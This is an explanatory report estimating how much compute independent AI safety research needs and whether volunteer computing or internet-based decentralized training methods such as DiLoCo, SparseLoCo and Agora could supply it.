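# Can pooled or decentralized compute support independent AI safety research at useful scale?

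## How much compute does safety research need, and how much do outsiders have?

AI safety research studies how AI systems come to do things their developers or the public don't want, and how to detect and prevent this. Some of the work is theoretical and needs no special equipment, but much of it is experimental. For example, researchers train a model to deceive and then try to catch it, trace an answer back through the network that produced it, or give a system thousands of test questions and count the failures. These experiments run on specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. A few companies have enormous amounts of it. University groups, small charities and individual researchers have far less, and one proposed remedy is for them to pool what they have.

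Pooled compute is computing power that several parties share, whether in one place or many. It takes three main forms. Some projects connect many owners' machines over ordinary internet links, and training a single model across those machines is called decentralized training. Governments fund research clouds, which are public computers that researchers apply to use. Some charities and university groups run nonprofit clusters, which are sets of AI chips at one or a few sites, bought or donated for research.

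These pools might help independent researchers, meaning those who can choose their questions and publish their answers without a model developer's permission. Professors, hobbyists and charity employees can all qualify. Safety researchers at AI companies usually don't, because their employers have a say in what they publish.

Whether a pool is big enough depends on the behaviour being studied. Useful scale means enough compute to run, repeat and publish an experiment on a model that shows that behaviour. The need for such a model is the hardest condition to meet. If only large models can keep up a deception over a long task, a thousand experiments on a small model will reveal very little about it, and a researcher with a small budget can't make up the difference by taking longer.

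### The basic terms

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and alter the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to their output. Most outside research uses open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Models process and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

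Building and using a model involves three stages, which require vastly different amounts of compute. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, and uses a large body of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or, in a safety experiment, to deliberately give it a bad behavior. Inference is running the finished model to produce output.

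One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, an addition or a multiplication, and researchers measure a training run by its total FLOPs. The chips that do this arithmetic are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. The amount of computation in a GPU-hour depends on the chip. The usual reference is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

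### Two rules of thumb

The first rule is that training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP. When a token passes through the network, which is called the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training then sends an error signal back through the network to work out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which adds another 4 FLOP. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

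The second rule is that a model's weights take 2 bytes of memory per parameter when stored in 16 bits, or 1 byte when stored less precisely in 8 bits. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model therefore take 64 gigabytes at 16 bits, and running the model takes additional memory.

Many very large models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token uses only a small part of the parameters. The compute needed per token depends only on the part in use, but the memory needed depends on all the parameters, since the next token may use any of them. An outsider can therefore have enough compute to run a very large open-weight model but not enough memory to hold it.

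Converting FLOP into chip-hours requires knowing the chip's speed. The *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, lists the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Research training mostly uses 16-bit numbers, which halves the rating, and chips spend much of their time waiting for data. We therefore assume that an H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, about 40% of its 16-bit rating.

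Measurements support that assumption reasonably well. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed a few steps of training on chips that academics commonly have and extrapolated to whole runs. For Pythia-6.9B, an open model from 2023 trained on about 300 billion tokens, the rule of thumb predicts 45 days on eight H100s, while Khandelwal and colleagues estimated 32 after searching through combinations of software settings. On average, their best settings trained the Pythia models 4.3 times faster than the defaults, so a group without a good engineer can easily need several times the figures that follow.

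### A ladder of needs

Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 3 million tokens (a few thousand documents of moderate length) takes 6 × 32 billion × 3 million, or about 5.8 × 10^17 FLOP. One H100 can do that much arithmetic in 24 minutes, but it doesn't have enough memory. Training has to store the weights and, for each parameter, a gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and some running averages that steady the adjustment. A common recipe uses 16 bytes per parameter in all, or 512 gigabytes, which takes at least seven H100s. Researchers often reduce this to a chip or two by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on.

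Pre-training a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, a modest run by today's open-weight standards, takes 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about 36,000 times as much as the fine-tuning run. The pre-training run would take roughly 14,600 H100-hours, or 76 days on a server with eight H100s.

For some studies, the hard part is fitting the model into memory. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. A server with eight H200 chips, a version of the H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory each, holds 1,128 gigabytes. That leaves 128 gigabytes for the text being processed and any internal activations the researcher wants to keep. At 16 bits, the same model needs two servers.

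Rental prices can convert these amounts of compute into dollars. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour and the H200 at $6.88 on 28 November 2026. These prices are uncertain. The H200 figure had risen 14.7% in a week, and in mid-October EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised H100 price of $3.53, well above the $2.74 customers were paying. Chips also don't always get cheaper to rent as they age. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, described a 40% rise in H100 rents earlier in 2026 as demand for AI services grew faster than supply.

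| Task | What it takes | Cost at late-November prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune 32 billion parameters on 3 million tokens | 0.4 H100-hours of arithmetic | about $1, or $24 for a server of eight H100s for an hour |
| Pre-train 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens | 83 H100-hours | about $250 |
| Pre-train 7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens | 14,600 H100-hours | about $43,000 |
| Hold a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits | eight H200s for as long as the study lasts | $55 an hour, or about $40,000 for 30 days |
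| Pre-train at the scale of GPT-4 (2023), about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates | 14 million H100-hours | about $41 million |

Keeping a trillion-parameter model loaded for a month costs almost as much as pre-training a 7-billion-parameter model. People who think of compute as something needed for training tend to overlook this expense.

The table gives the price of one successful run, but an experiment rarely takes only one. Comparing a treated model with an untreated one, and repeating each three times to see whether the difference is due to chance, takes six runs. Six runs cost under $150 for fine-tuning and about $258,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Mistakes and dead ends add to that. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked authors what hardware they had used and compared their answers with what their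 papers disclosed. Of the 140 papers with both figures, 65 disclosed fewer GPUs than their authors had used. Respondents suggested that the extra GPUs could have been used for experiments left out of the final version.

### What outsiders have

The commonly quoted figure for academic compute comes from a small survey. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues circulated a questionnaire for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions answered, most of them PhD students. They were asked what one person could use for one project, not what a whole department owned. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with more access could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had any access to H100s, then the newest data-centre chip, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud compute.

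Fifty volunteers from the authors' wider circle are weak evidence about academia, and people with a grievance about GPUs may have been keener to reply. But newer evidence of a different kind supports the same conclusion. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs among accepted papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as language models) at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. The mean was 46, because a few papers used thousands. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted hardware details from papers at the three main conferences on language processing. In 2025 the median paper that disclosed its hardware used the equivalent of four A100s, the generation before the H100, and only 11.7% of papers with a stated GPU count used nine or more. Both collections include papers from companies,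 so the academic median is unlikely to be higher.

Chen and colleagues found that the median academic paper's compute capacity grew almost fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025, mostly because researchers moved to newer chips and from one or two GPUs to between three and eight. No later survey seems to have replaced the one from 2024, which Allen and Taufer still relied on in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* in November 2026. Counts of the hardware institutions own suggest slightly better access. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) gives an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, or about one for every three people, so a researcher can use four at once only when others are not using theirs. One of Khandelwal's respondents reported waits of two or three days, and another said that queues got much longer before conference deadlines.

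Four GPUs are easily enough for fine-tuning, at least with the memory-saving methods. They can also pre-train a very small model. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model trained on the same 300 billion tokens as the larger Pythia model, would take 18 days on four A100s. Four GPUs are not enough for the 7-billion-parameter run. Hao and colleagues put the median project length at 123 days, and four H100s running continuously for that long supply about 11,800 GPU-hours, less than a single run requires. A trillion-parameter model does not fit in four GPUs of any common type. Adding machines often doesn't help, because 41% of respondents to the 2024 survey said their cluster could not run one job across several machines. One respondent called this "a bummer for fitting any greater than 7B-parameter models".

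The missing cloud budgets matter more than they may seem to. Khandelwal and colleagues explained them by price. Over five years, a university could own a server of eight A100s for under $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon would have cost about $650,000. Buying makes sense for a machine in constant use, but safety experiments often need a lot of hardware briefly, and then renting is cheaper. The Pythia-1B run takes eight days on four H100s. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with those four chips at $130,000, whereas renting them for eight days at the late-November price would cost about $2,300. A researcher with access to a university cluster but no money for rent cannot take the cheaper option. This is the need that a pool can best meet, because it gives many people short turns on a machine that none of them could justify buying.

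The companies have far more compute than outsiders. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to computing power equal to 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. At the central estimate, OpenAI's chips supply 14,600 H100-hours in half a minute. The estimate is based on the electrical power that OpenAI has disclosed and compares chips by their rated 8-bit speed, so it is rough. It is also a year old, and OpenAI has since committed to roughly tripling its spending on compute.

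That comparison somewhat overstates the company's advantage in safety research. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, according to Epoch AI, and most of the rest had nothing to do with safety. It would be better to compare outside researchers with safety teams inside the companies, but there is little information on how much compute those teams get. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a laboratory might divide its chips, assumes 5% for safety, a figure from a scenario and not from any company's accounts. If that figure were right for OpenAI, the safety share would equal about 87,000 H100s. No pool of academics' spare machines will match that. The more sensible aim is to raise independent researchers from four chips to a few dozen or a few hundred for the weeks they need them.

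### Does compute limit good research?

The evidence that more chips lead to better research is weaker than one might expect, so more chips may not be all that outsiders need.

The largest study, by Chen and colleagues, compared the computing hardware behind 13,921 papers from 2020 to 2025 with the papers' later success. Hardware was far more concentrated than success. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of disclosed capacity, but only 27% to 32% of citations and 20% to 33% of awards. After controlling for topic, year, venue and team size, having ten times the hardware was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentage points higher among papers on the same topic from the same year. Knowing a paper's hardware barely improved predictions of its success. Hardware-rich papers reached the most-cited tenth 14.5% of the time,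 compared with 9.1% for other papers.

Hao and colleagues found much the same among 5,889 papers on foundation models. The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations, while total processing speed correlated more strongly. They also compared 613 rejected or withdrawn papers from the ICLR conference with the accepted ones. The rejected papers had used less compute on average, but the two distributions were very similar.

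Neither study measures causation, and both rely on incomplete disclosure. Only about one in six papers in Hao's collection gave the number of GPUs used. Chen's measure is the rated speed of the largest set of chips a paper mentions, so eight A100s count the same whether they ran for an hour or three months. A more serious problem is that both studies consist almost entirely of completed papers, so they largely miss experiments that a shortage of compute prevented. Researchers also choose questions that fit their hardware. If they choose well, the field will show only a weak link between hardware and success, even if most of them lacked the compute for the best questions.

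There are signs of that kind of selection. In the 2024 survey, 17% of respondents ran pre-training experiments on models below a billion parameters, while 70% to 80% used their GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, inference and training small models. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster at three out of five or lower. Hao and colleagues found significantly more GPUs per paper only in pre-training work. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of how this can hold back a field. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that connects images with text, in 2021, researchers credited much of its success to a particular training objective. Controlled experiments showed three years later that they had given it too much credit. A safety claim that rests on one company's training run could go unchecked for as long.

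The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed researchers about what limits their work. It received 410 responses, 67% from academia and 29% from industry, according to *The AI innovation race* by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. More respondents said that talent limited their choice of projects than said compute did, and more had turned down a project for lack of data than for lack of compute. Academic and industry researchers reported similar levels of hardware use and similar levels of worry about it. CSET concluded that compute is not an all-purpose way to advance AI, and warned that providing large amounts of it might widen existing inequalities.

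The survey is good evidence that not every AI researcher is short of chips, but it is weaker evidence about safety research today. It covers AI research of every kind, and AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024) discussed its findings in April 2024, so the answers come from a time when fewer researchers worked on very large models. The heaviest users of compute were also the most worried about not having enough and the most likely to spend extra money on it. A safety researcher who wants to pre-train a series of models, or study the internals of one with a trillion parameters, has needs much closer to theirs than to those of the average respondent.

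Researchers who study a company's newest model by sending it questions over the internet may have little need for their own GPUs. Chen and colleagues point out that such work can depend on a great deal of computing even when the researchers own no hardware, and that researchers are increasingly divided by their access to models, their budgets and what the platforms disclose. A pool of chips can run any model whose weights a researcher can obtain, but it doesn't help someone who needs weights that a developer keeps private.

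## What did volunteer computing achieve, and which safety tasks suit it?

The oldest large pools of compute are home computers whose owners lend them to science. SETI@home, a search for radio signals from other civilisations, started at the University of California, Berkeley, in May 1999, and press coverage soon brought it about a million active participants. Volunteers pay for the machines and the electricity, which makes this about the cheapest compute a researcher can get, but it suits only some problems and doesn't suit training a language model.

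### Dividing and checking the work

SETI@home analysed recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico. According to *Status of the UC-Berkeley SETI Efforts* (2011), the project split the recordings into 256 narrow frequency bands and cut those into 107-second pieces called work units. A volunteer's computer downloaded a work unit, searched it for pulses and other patterns, and returned a short list of its findings. No work unit depended on another, so a volunteer who switched off the computer for a week did little harm. The computers spent far more time calculating than communicating. A work unit held about a million two-bit samples, or a quarter of a megabyte, and *SETI@home* (2025), a technical history of the project, reports that analysing one without a GPU typically took over two hours.

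Some results came back wrong because of overheated processors, software bugs and occasional cheating by volunteers who wanted credit for work they hadn't done. The server therefore sent each work unit to two computers and accepted the results if they matched. If they didn't, it sent the unit to a third. Different processors round numbers differently, so two results counted as matching if their frequencies were within 0.1 Hz and their signal power within 1%. Doing everything twice halves a pool's useful capacity. SETI@home later stopped duplicating most work done by computers with a good record, while still checking them at random, and the loss of capacity fell to a few percent.

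In 2005 the project moved to BOINC, software developed at the same university to handle these chores for any project. In *BOINC*, Anderson (2019) counted about 30 volunteer projects with 700,000 active devices. In some programs, tiny rounding differences grow until two correct answers look nothing alike. For these programs, the BOINC server can send both copies of a job to computers with the same kind of processor and operating system. Anderson, who led BOINC's development, thought volunteer computing was less suitable for jobs that need extreme amounts of memory or move a lot of data for each calculation.

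### What volunteers delivered

SETI@home performed roughly 6 × 10^23 operations in total. That is enough to pre-train the 7-billion-parameter model 28 times, but at the speed assumed when pricing that model earlier, 48 H100s could do as many operations in a year. The comparison favours the H100, because its speed is for 16-bit numbers, which are too coarse for much scientific work. The total is also rough, and it implies a higher average speed than the 600 trillion operations a second that *SETI@home* gives for 2020. The project hasn't found another civilisation, but it produced 200 candidate signals, which its astronomers are observing again with FAST, a radio telescope in China.

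Folding@home, which began in October 2000, simulates how proteins move. Such a simulation is hard to divide among computers because each moment depends on the one before. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009) estimates that one processor could simulate about a nanosecond of motion per day, so a few microseconds would have taken years. The project's researchers replaced one long simulation with many short ones that could run independently, then combined the results statistically. In about a year, more than 40,000 participants contributed 10,000 years of processor time.

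During the COVID-19 pandemic, Folding@home turned to the proteins of the new coronavirus and grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) says that many people had felt helpless and were drawn by the chance to act. It estimates a peak of 1.01 × 10^18 operations a second, five times the peak of the fastest conventional supercomputer. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 2.43 × 10^18. The estimates probably differ because Zimmerman and colleagues counted only devices active within three days and assumed that each was slower than a graphics card from before 2015, whereas the project's website used a longer window. Even the higher figure equals only about 6,000 H100s doing 16-bit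 arithmetic.

The volunteers' computers simulated a total of 0.1 seconds of protein motion. The simulations showed the virus's spike protein opening much wider than experiments had captured, which helped explain how antibodies reach parts of it that seem buried. They also revealed more than 50 hidden pockets where a drug might attach. Zimmerman and colleagues released the data, and groups including the COVID Moonshot, a collaboration to develop a patent-free antiviral, used it. The findings were useful leads for drug developers, but far from finished drugs.

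There seems to be no published count of Folding@home's devices after 2020 that is comparable with the one from the pandemic, so it's difficult to say how far participation has fallen. *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026*, a forum thread by StefanR5R (2026), shows teams still competing for points, but not how many people remain. There is better data for SETI@home, which went from 350,000 active computers in 2006 to 140,000 in 2020. Its speed still rose sixfold because the remaining volunteers had better machines. Leader boards helped to keep them, and some people bought computers with several GPUs to climb the rankings. A safety project would have to find its own way to motivate volunteers, and it probably couldn't count on anything like a pandemic.

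The financial case has weakened too. Anderson estimated that a large project cost about $100,000 a year to run and that renting the same capacity from Amazon would cost $42 million. Such a project averaged about 10^15 operations a second, which 2.5 H100s can now match for AI work. At the late-November price, they cost about $65,000 a year. Volunteers' computers have also become faster, so a new project could do much better than the old ones, but only on work those computers can handle.

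### Why training a language model fits badly

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software calculates a gradient for every parameter and updates the weights before the next batch starts. Many machines can share a batch, but they have to combine their gradients before any can continue, so one slow or disconnected computer can hold up the rest.

The gradients are also far larger than SETI@home's quarter of a megabyte. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they take up 28 gigabytes at 32 bits per value. At 60 megabits a second, which Epoch AI uses as a typical home upload speed, sending them takes 62 minutes and receiving the combined result takes another 62. Training on 500 billion tokens in batches of 4 million takes 125,000 steps, so the transfers alone would take about 30 years. Epoch AI calculates that the largest model home users could synchronise in under ten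 minutes has about 600 million parameters. Newer training methods greatly reduce this traffic, but they depart from the classic volunteer design.

Memory is just as limiting. At 16 bytes per parameter, fully training the same 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 gigabytes on each machine that holds a copy. NumberFields@home's *Top computers*, a ranking of the most productive machines on a BOINC mathematics project, includes gaming cards with about 12 and 16 gigabytes of memory. A 16-gigabyte card can fully train a model of at most one billion parameters, and the limit is lower once the memory for the text being processed is counted.

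### Attempts to adapt the design

In 2020 Ryabinin and Gusev proposed Learning@home, which divides the model itself among volunteers. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, so each computer can hold just a few of the model's parts, called experts. No computer needs enough memory for the whole model, and the run continues if one computer drops out.

A year later volunteers trained sahajBERT, a language model for Bengali. BigDATAwire (2021) reported that 40 people with 91 devices finished it in eight days, 1.8 times faster than eight Nvidia V100s, a data-centre chip from 2017. But sahajBERT has only about 18 million parameters because its design reuses the same weights in every layer, so a full set of gradients takes about ten seconds to upload. Ryabinin, who also worked on this project, thought its method could probably train models of up to about a billion parameters. The same approach produced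 an image-generating model in Training Transformers Together, a public demonstration that has now finished.

Petals, a system from 2022, is mainly for running large models. Each volunteer's computer holds a few layers, and the intermediate results for each token pass from one computer to the next. Willison tried it with BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, and reports in *Petals* that he had to download only 8 of the model's 352 gigabytes. The intermediate results are about 29 kilobytes per token, small enough for home connections to carry. The system produced about one token a second, which is tolerable for a conversation, but at that speed a 500-token answer takes over eight minutes. SwarmLLM, a newer project, splits models of 14 and 70 billion parameters in a similar way.

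CrowdGPT, launched in 2026, has returned to training. Its participants train a small model together on their own computers. *Crowd-v1*, CrowdGPT's page describing the model, gives its size as 657,787,392 parameters in one place and about 502 million in another. The layer dimensions imply the larger number, but the listed weight size, about 1 gigabyte at 16 bits, fits the smaller one. At either size, the model is close to Epoch AI's limit for home connections. At the larger size, training takes 10.5 gigabytes of memory, which just fits on a 12-gigabyte gaming card.

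The weights on that page are random starting values, so they provide no evidence of how well the model learns. Even if the training succeeds, it will use little compute. A common rule of thumb is to train on at least 20 tokens per parameter, or about 13 billion tokens here. One rented H100 could do that much training in 36 hours for $106. Good commercial models of this size train on far more text, so matching them would take much longer. For now, CrowdGPT is mainly useful as a test of whether strangers' home computers can train a model together at all.

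### Which safety tasks divide well

A safety task suits volunteer computing if one home computer can finish a useful piece of it without waiting for other computers. The piece must also fit in that computer's memory and be worth the time it takes to download.

| Task | What one volunteer would do | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Generate model answers | Run the model on a batch of questions | Good, if the model fits on one machine |
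| Score transcripts | Run a grading model on a batch of transcripts | Good, if the transcripts can be public |
| Compare many small fine-tuning runs | Complete one run | Good for small models |
| Pre-train a model | Work on part of every step | Poor |
| Read the internals of a large model | Hold some of the layers and send out their activations | Poor |

CTPwiki's *Stable Horde* describes a network, also known as AI Horde, in which volunteers lend their GPUs to generate text and images for others. Each request goes to a single volunteer. Training can include a stage that is split up in the same way. Epoch AI describes a 2025 run called INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines generated attempts at problems and a separate set of machines used those attempts to update the model.

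Home computers can run a growing range of models. *AI On Your Gaming PC* (Williams, 2026) describes Strata, software that runs a 125-billion-parameter model on gaming hardware. The model has 24,576 small experts and uses only ten for each token. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a program that runs a 1.5-terabyte model with 25 gigabytes of memory, though slowly. A volunteer would need over two days to download that model at 60 megabits a second.

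Evaluations would benefit from the extra runs that pooled computers could provide. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026), a proposal for spreading evaluation across many owners' machines, reports ten runs of one model on HumanEval, a programming test. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.67, while the gap among the ten best models on the official leaderboard was only 0.91. A ranking based on single runs could therefore easily be wrong. Repeated runs are independent of one another, so they can be divided among machines.

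Checking generated answers is harder than checking radio signals. Language models usually choose each token partly at random. Even if two computers use the same random numbers, a rounding difference can change one token and then everything after it. BOINC's remedy of matching the hardware would help, but fewer machines could be used. Scores are easier to compare, because a grading model can return a single number or label. Volunteers can read whatever they process, so volunteer computing is a bad way to run an evaluation whose questions must stay secret.

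Volunteer computing is poorly suited to reading a model's internals, but Petals is a partial exception because it lets users see the intermediate results passed between layers. Recording all of these results would require a lot of data transfer. BLOOM's 70 layers produce about 2 megabytes per token, so a study of 10 million tokens would have to collect 20 terabytes, which would take a month over a 60-megabit-per-second connection. Small models avoid this problem because a volunteer can analyse one locally and return only a summary.

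Suppose 1,000 volunteers each have a 16-gigabyte gaming card that does AI work at a tenth of the speed of an H100. Anderson cites studies in which desktop computers were available about 60% of the time, so the pool would equal 60 H100s. A researcher wants to compare 50 fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model by collecting ten answers from each to 10,000 questions. At 500 tokens an answer, the job requires 2.5 billion tokens and 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so this estimate assumes four times as many hours as training would need for the same amount of computation, or 97 H100-hours. Each volunteer would first spend 16 minutes downloading the model at 8 bits per parameter. The pool could then finish in under two hours, or just over three if every answer were computed twice. Pre-training the same model would take the pool ten days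 of computation and, without the newer methods, 30 years of data transfers.

The sorting holds up, but recruiting 1,000 volunteers for this experiment still wouldn't make sense, because renting H100s for it would cost $287. A volunteer pool would make financial sense only with a steady supply of work. Renting 60 H100s all year costs about $1.55 million, compared with Anderson's $100,000 for running a volunteer project. A shared evaluation service for many research groups might generate enough work to justify a pool, but a single group studying small models probably wouldn't.

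## How can many owners train one model over the internet?

Pre-training the 7-billion-parameter model on home computers would require 30 years of data transfers, and larger models would take longer. Epoch AI estimated the time for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters that took about 235,000 updates to train. For each update, sending and receiving a full set of 32-bit gradients over a 60-megabit-per-second link would take about eight days, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

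That figure is the number of exchanges multiplied by the size of each one and divided by the speed of the link. Participants can't do much about their links, so researchers have worked on making the exchanges fewer and smaller. They have also found ways to divide the work so that participants exchange something smaller than a set of gradients. With these methods, groups have trained models with tens of billions of parameters over the internet, though mostly on machines far more powerful than a home computer.

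### Synchronizing rarely

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, did away with the exchange of gradients at every step. Their method lets the copies of the model drift apart for a while and then brings them back together. One round has four parts:

1. Every peer (one participant's machine or group of machines) starts with the same weights, θ(t−1), and its own share of the training text.
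2. Peer i trains alone for H steps, known as inner steps, and ends up with its own weights, θᵢ(t).
3. The peer subtracts its new weights from the old ones: Δᵢ(t) = θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t). The result is a pseudo-gradient. It takes the place of a gradient in the next calculation, although it covers H steps of training.
4. The peers average their pseudo-gradients into Δ(t) and use the average to update the shared weights. This is the outer step.

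The formula for the outer step is:

m(t) = β m(t−1) + Δ(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α [Δ(t) + β m(t)]

Here α is the outer learning rate, which sets the size of the update. Momentum, m, is a running total of past pseudo-gradients, and β sets how quickly the old ones fade. If α is 1 and β is 0, the new shared weights are the average of the peers' weights. Momentum moves the model further in directions that successive rounds have in common, and Douillard and colleagues got much better results with it.

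In a test with eight peers and 500 inner steps per round, the method trained a 150-million-parameter model to a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ordinary training with the same amount of data and compute reached 15.30, even though it exchanged gradients 500 times as often. Using the same compute for eight times as many sequential steps gave 14.72 but took eight times as long. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

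For the 671-billion-parameter model, 500 inner steps per round would cut the 5,000 years to about ten. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated training at that size in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They found that keeping the chips busy half the time requires a link of 324 gigabits a second with ordinary training, but only 1.7 gigabits a second when synchronizing every 300 steps. That is still 28 times Epoch AI's figure for home upload speed.

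*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a way to reduce the time peers spend waiting to synchronize. As Epoch AI explains, the peers synchronize different parts of the model in turn while training continues, and they send values in 4 bits instead of 32. Combined with infrequent synchronization, this reduces the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with ordinary training.

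### Sending only the largest changes

A peer using DiLoCo still sends a number for every parameter. Many of the changes are small, so sending only the largest would reduce the data sent. But Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, found that simply adding this to DiLoCo makes the model much worse. They proposed SparseLoCo, in which each peer keeps a record of the changes it hasn't sent and drops DiLoCo's momentum.

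Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model. They give three equations for what peer r does in round t:

Δᵣ(t) = θ(t) − θᵣ(t, H)

Δ̂ᵣ(t) = Q(Top-k(β eᵣ(t) + Δᵣ(t)))

eᵣ(t+1) = β eᵣ(t) + Δᵣ(t) − Δ̂ᵣ(t)

The first equation is the pseudo-gradient again. θ(t) is the shared weights at the start of the round, and θᵣ(t, H) is the peer's weights after H inner steps (30 in this run). In the second equation, eᵣ(t) is the error buffer, where the peer stores unsent changes, and β is a decay factor of 0.95 that shrinks old entries. Top-k keeps the k values with the largest absolute values, and Q rounds each to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. The peer sends the result, Δ̂ᵣ(t). The third equation puts everything else, including the rounding error, into the buffer for the next round. Each peer then averages all the peers' updates, multiplies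 the average by the outer learning rate α, and subtracts the result from the shared weights.

Suppose a peer has two parameters and can send only the larger change each round. Each round of training changes the first parameter by 1.0 and the second by 0.4. The peer sends the first change in rounds one and two, and carries 95% of the unsent second change into the next round. The second change is therefore 0.4 in round one and 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.78 in round two. In round three it reaches 1.14, which is larger than 1.0, so the peer sends it. A small change that recurs is sent late, while one that doesn't recur shrinks toward zero.

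This accumulation acts much like momentum. To test this, Sarfi and colleagues gave each DiLoCo peer its own momentum and deleted the largest entries after every round, as happens in an error buffer. The resulting model's loss (its prediction error) was 2.761, compared with 2.760 for normal DiLoCo and 2.868 without momentum.

SparseLoCo reached a lower loss than DiLoCo in the paper's main test, which trained a 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with eight peers. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69, DiLoCo 2.76, and SparseLoCo 2.70 when it sent about 3% of the values. Over the run, gradients in ordinary training totaled 2.5 terabytes per peer, while SparseLoCo's updates totaled 2.8 gigabytes. When SparseLoCo sent less than 1% of the values, its loss rose to 2.79, higher than DiLoCo's.

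In the 72-billion-parameter run, each peer uploads about 4,400 times less data than if it sent full gradients at every step. The software divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096, and a full block at 32 bits per value would take 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits. SparseLoCo sends only 64 values per block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, which is enough to number 4,096 positions. That makes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 146 times fewer, and shrinks an update to all 72 billion parameters from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Peers also synchronize every 30 steps instead of at every step, which reduces uploads by another factor of 30.

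Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the machines were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter run that used DiLoCo and 8-bit updates.

However, the 70 seconds don't fit the link speeds in the same paper, which are at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, a peer would need 143 seconds to upload its 2 gigabytes and about ten minutes to download the updates of 19 other peers. The machines would then work only 60% to 70% of the time. The calculated times would be much closer to the reported 70 seconds if each of a peer's eight GPUs had its own link at those speeds. Another weakness of the method is that peers choose different values to send and each peer downloads every update, so doubling the number of peers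 roughly doubles each peer's download.

### Splitting the model into stages

With DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every peer has to hold the whole model. In the 72-billion-parameter run, each peer needed at least eight B200s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips newer than the H100. Pipeline splitting lowers that requirement by giving each machine only some of the layers, as Petals does for running a model. SWARM (2023) applied the idea to training on unreliable machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Pluralis Research developed it much further and used it to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model mostly on consumer GPUs.

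Agora cuts the model's 32 layers into seven stages, and several machines hold copies of each stage. A coordinating program, which needs no GPU, sends a piece of text to a machine with the first stage. The program gets back the activations (the intermediate results) and passes them to a machine with the second stage, and so on until the last stage calculates the error. It gives more work to faster machines and skips any that have gone offline. The error signal has to travel back through the same machines in reverse order, because the copies of a stage differ slightly. In a test with a billion-parameter model, letting any copy handle this backward step left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

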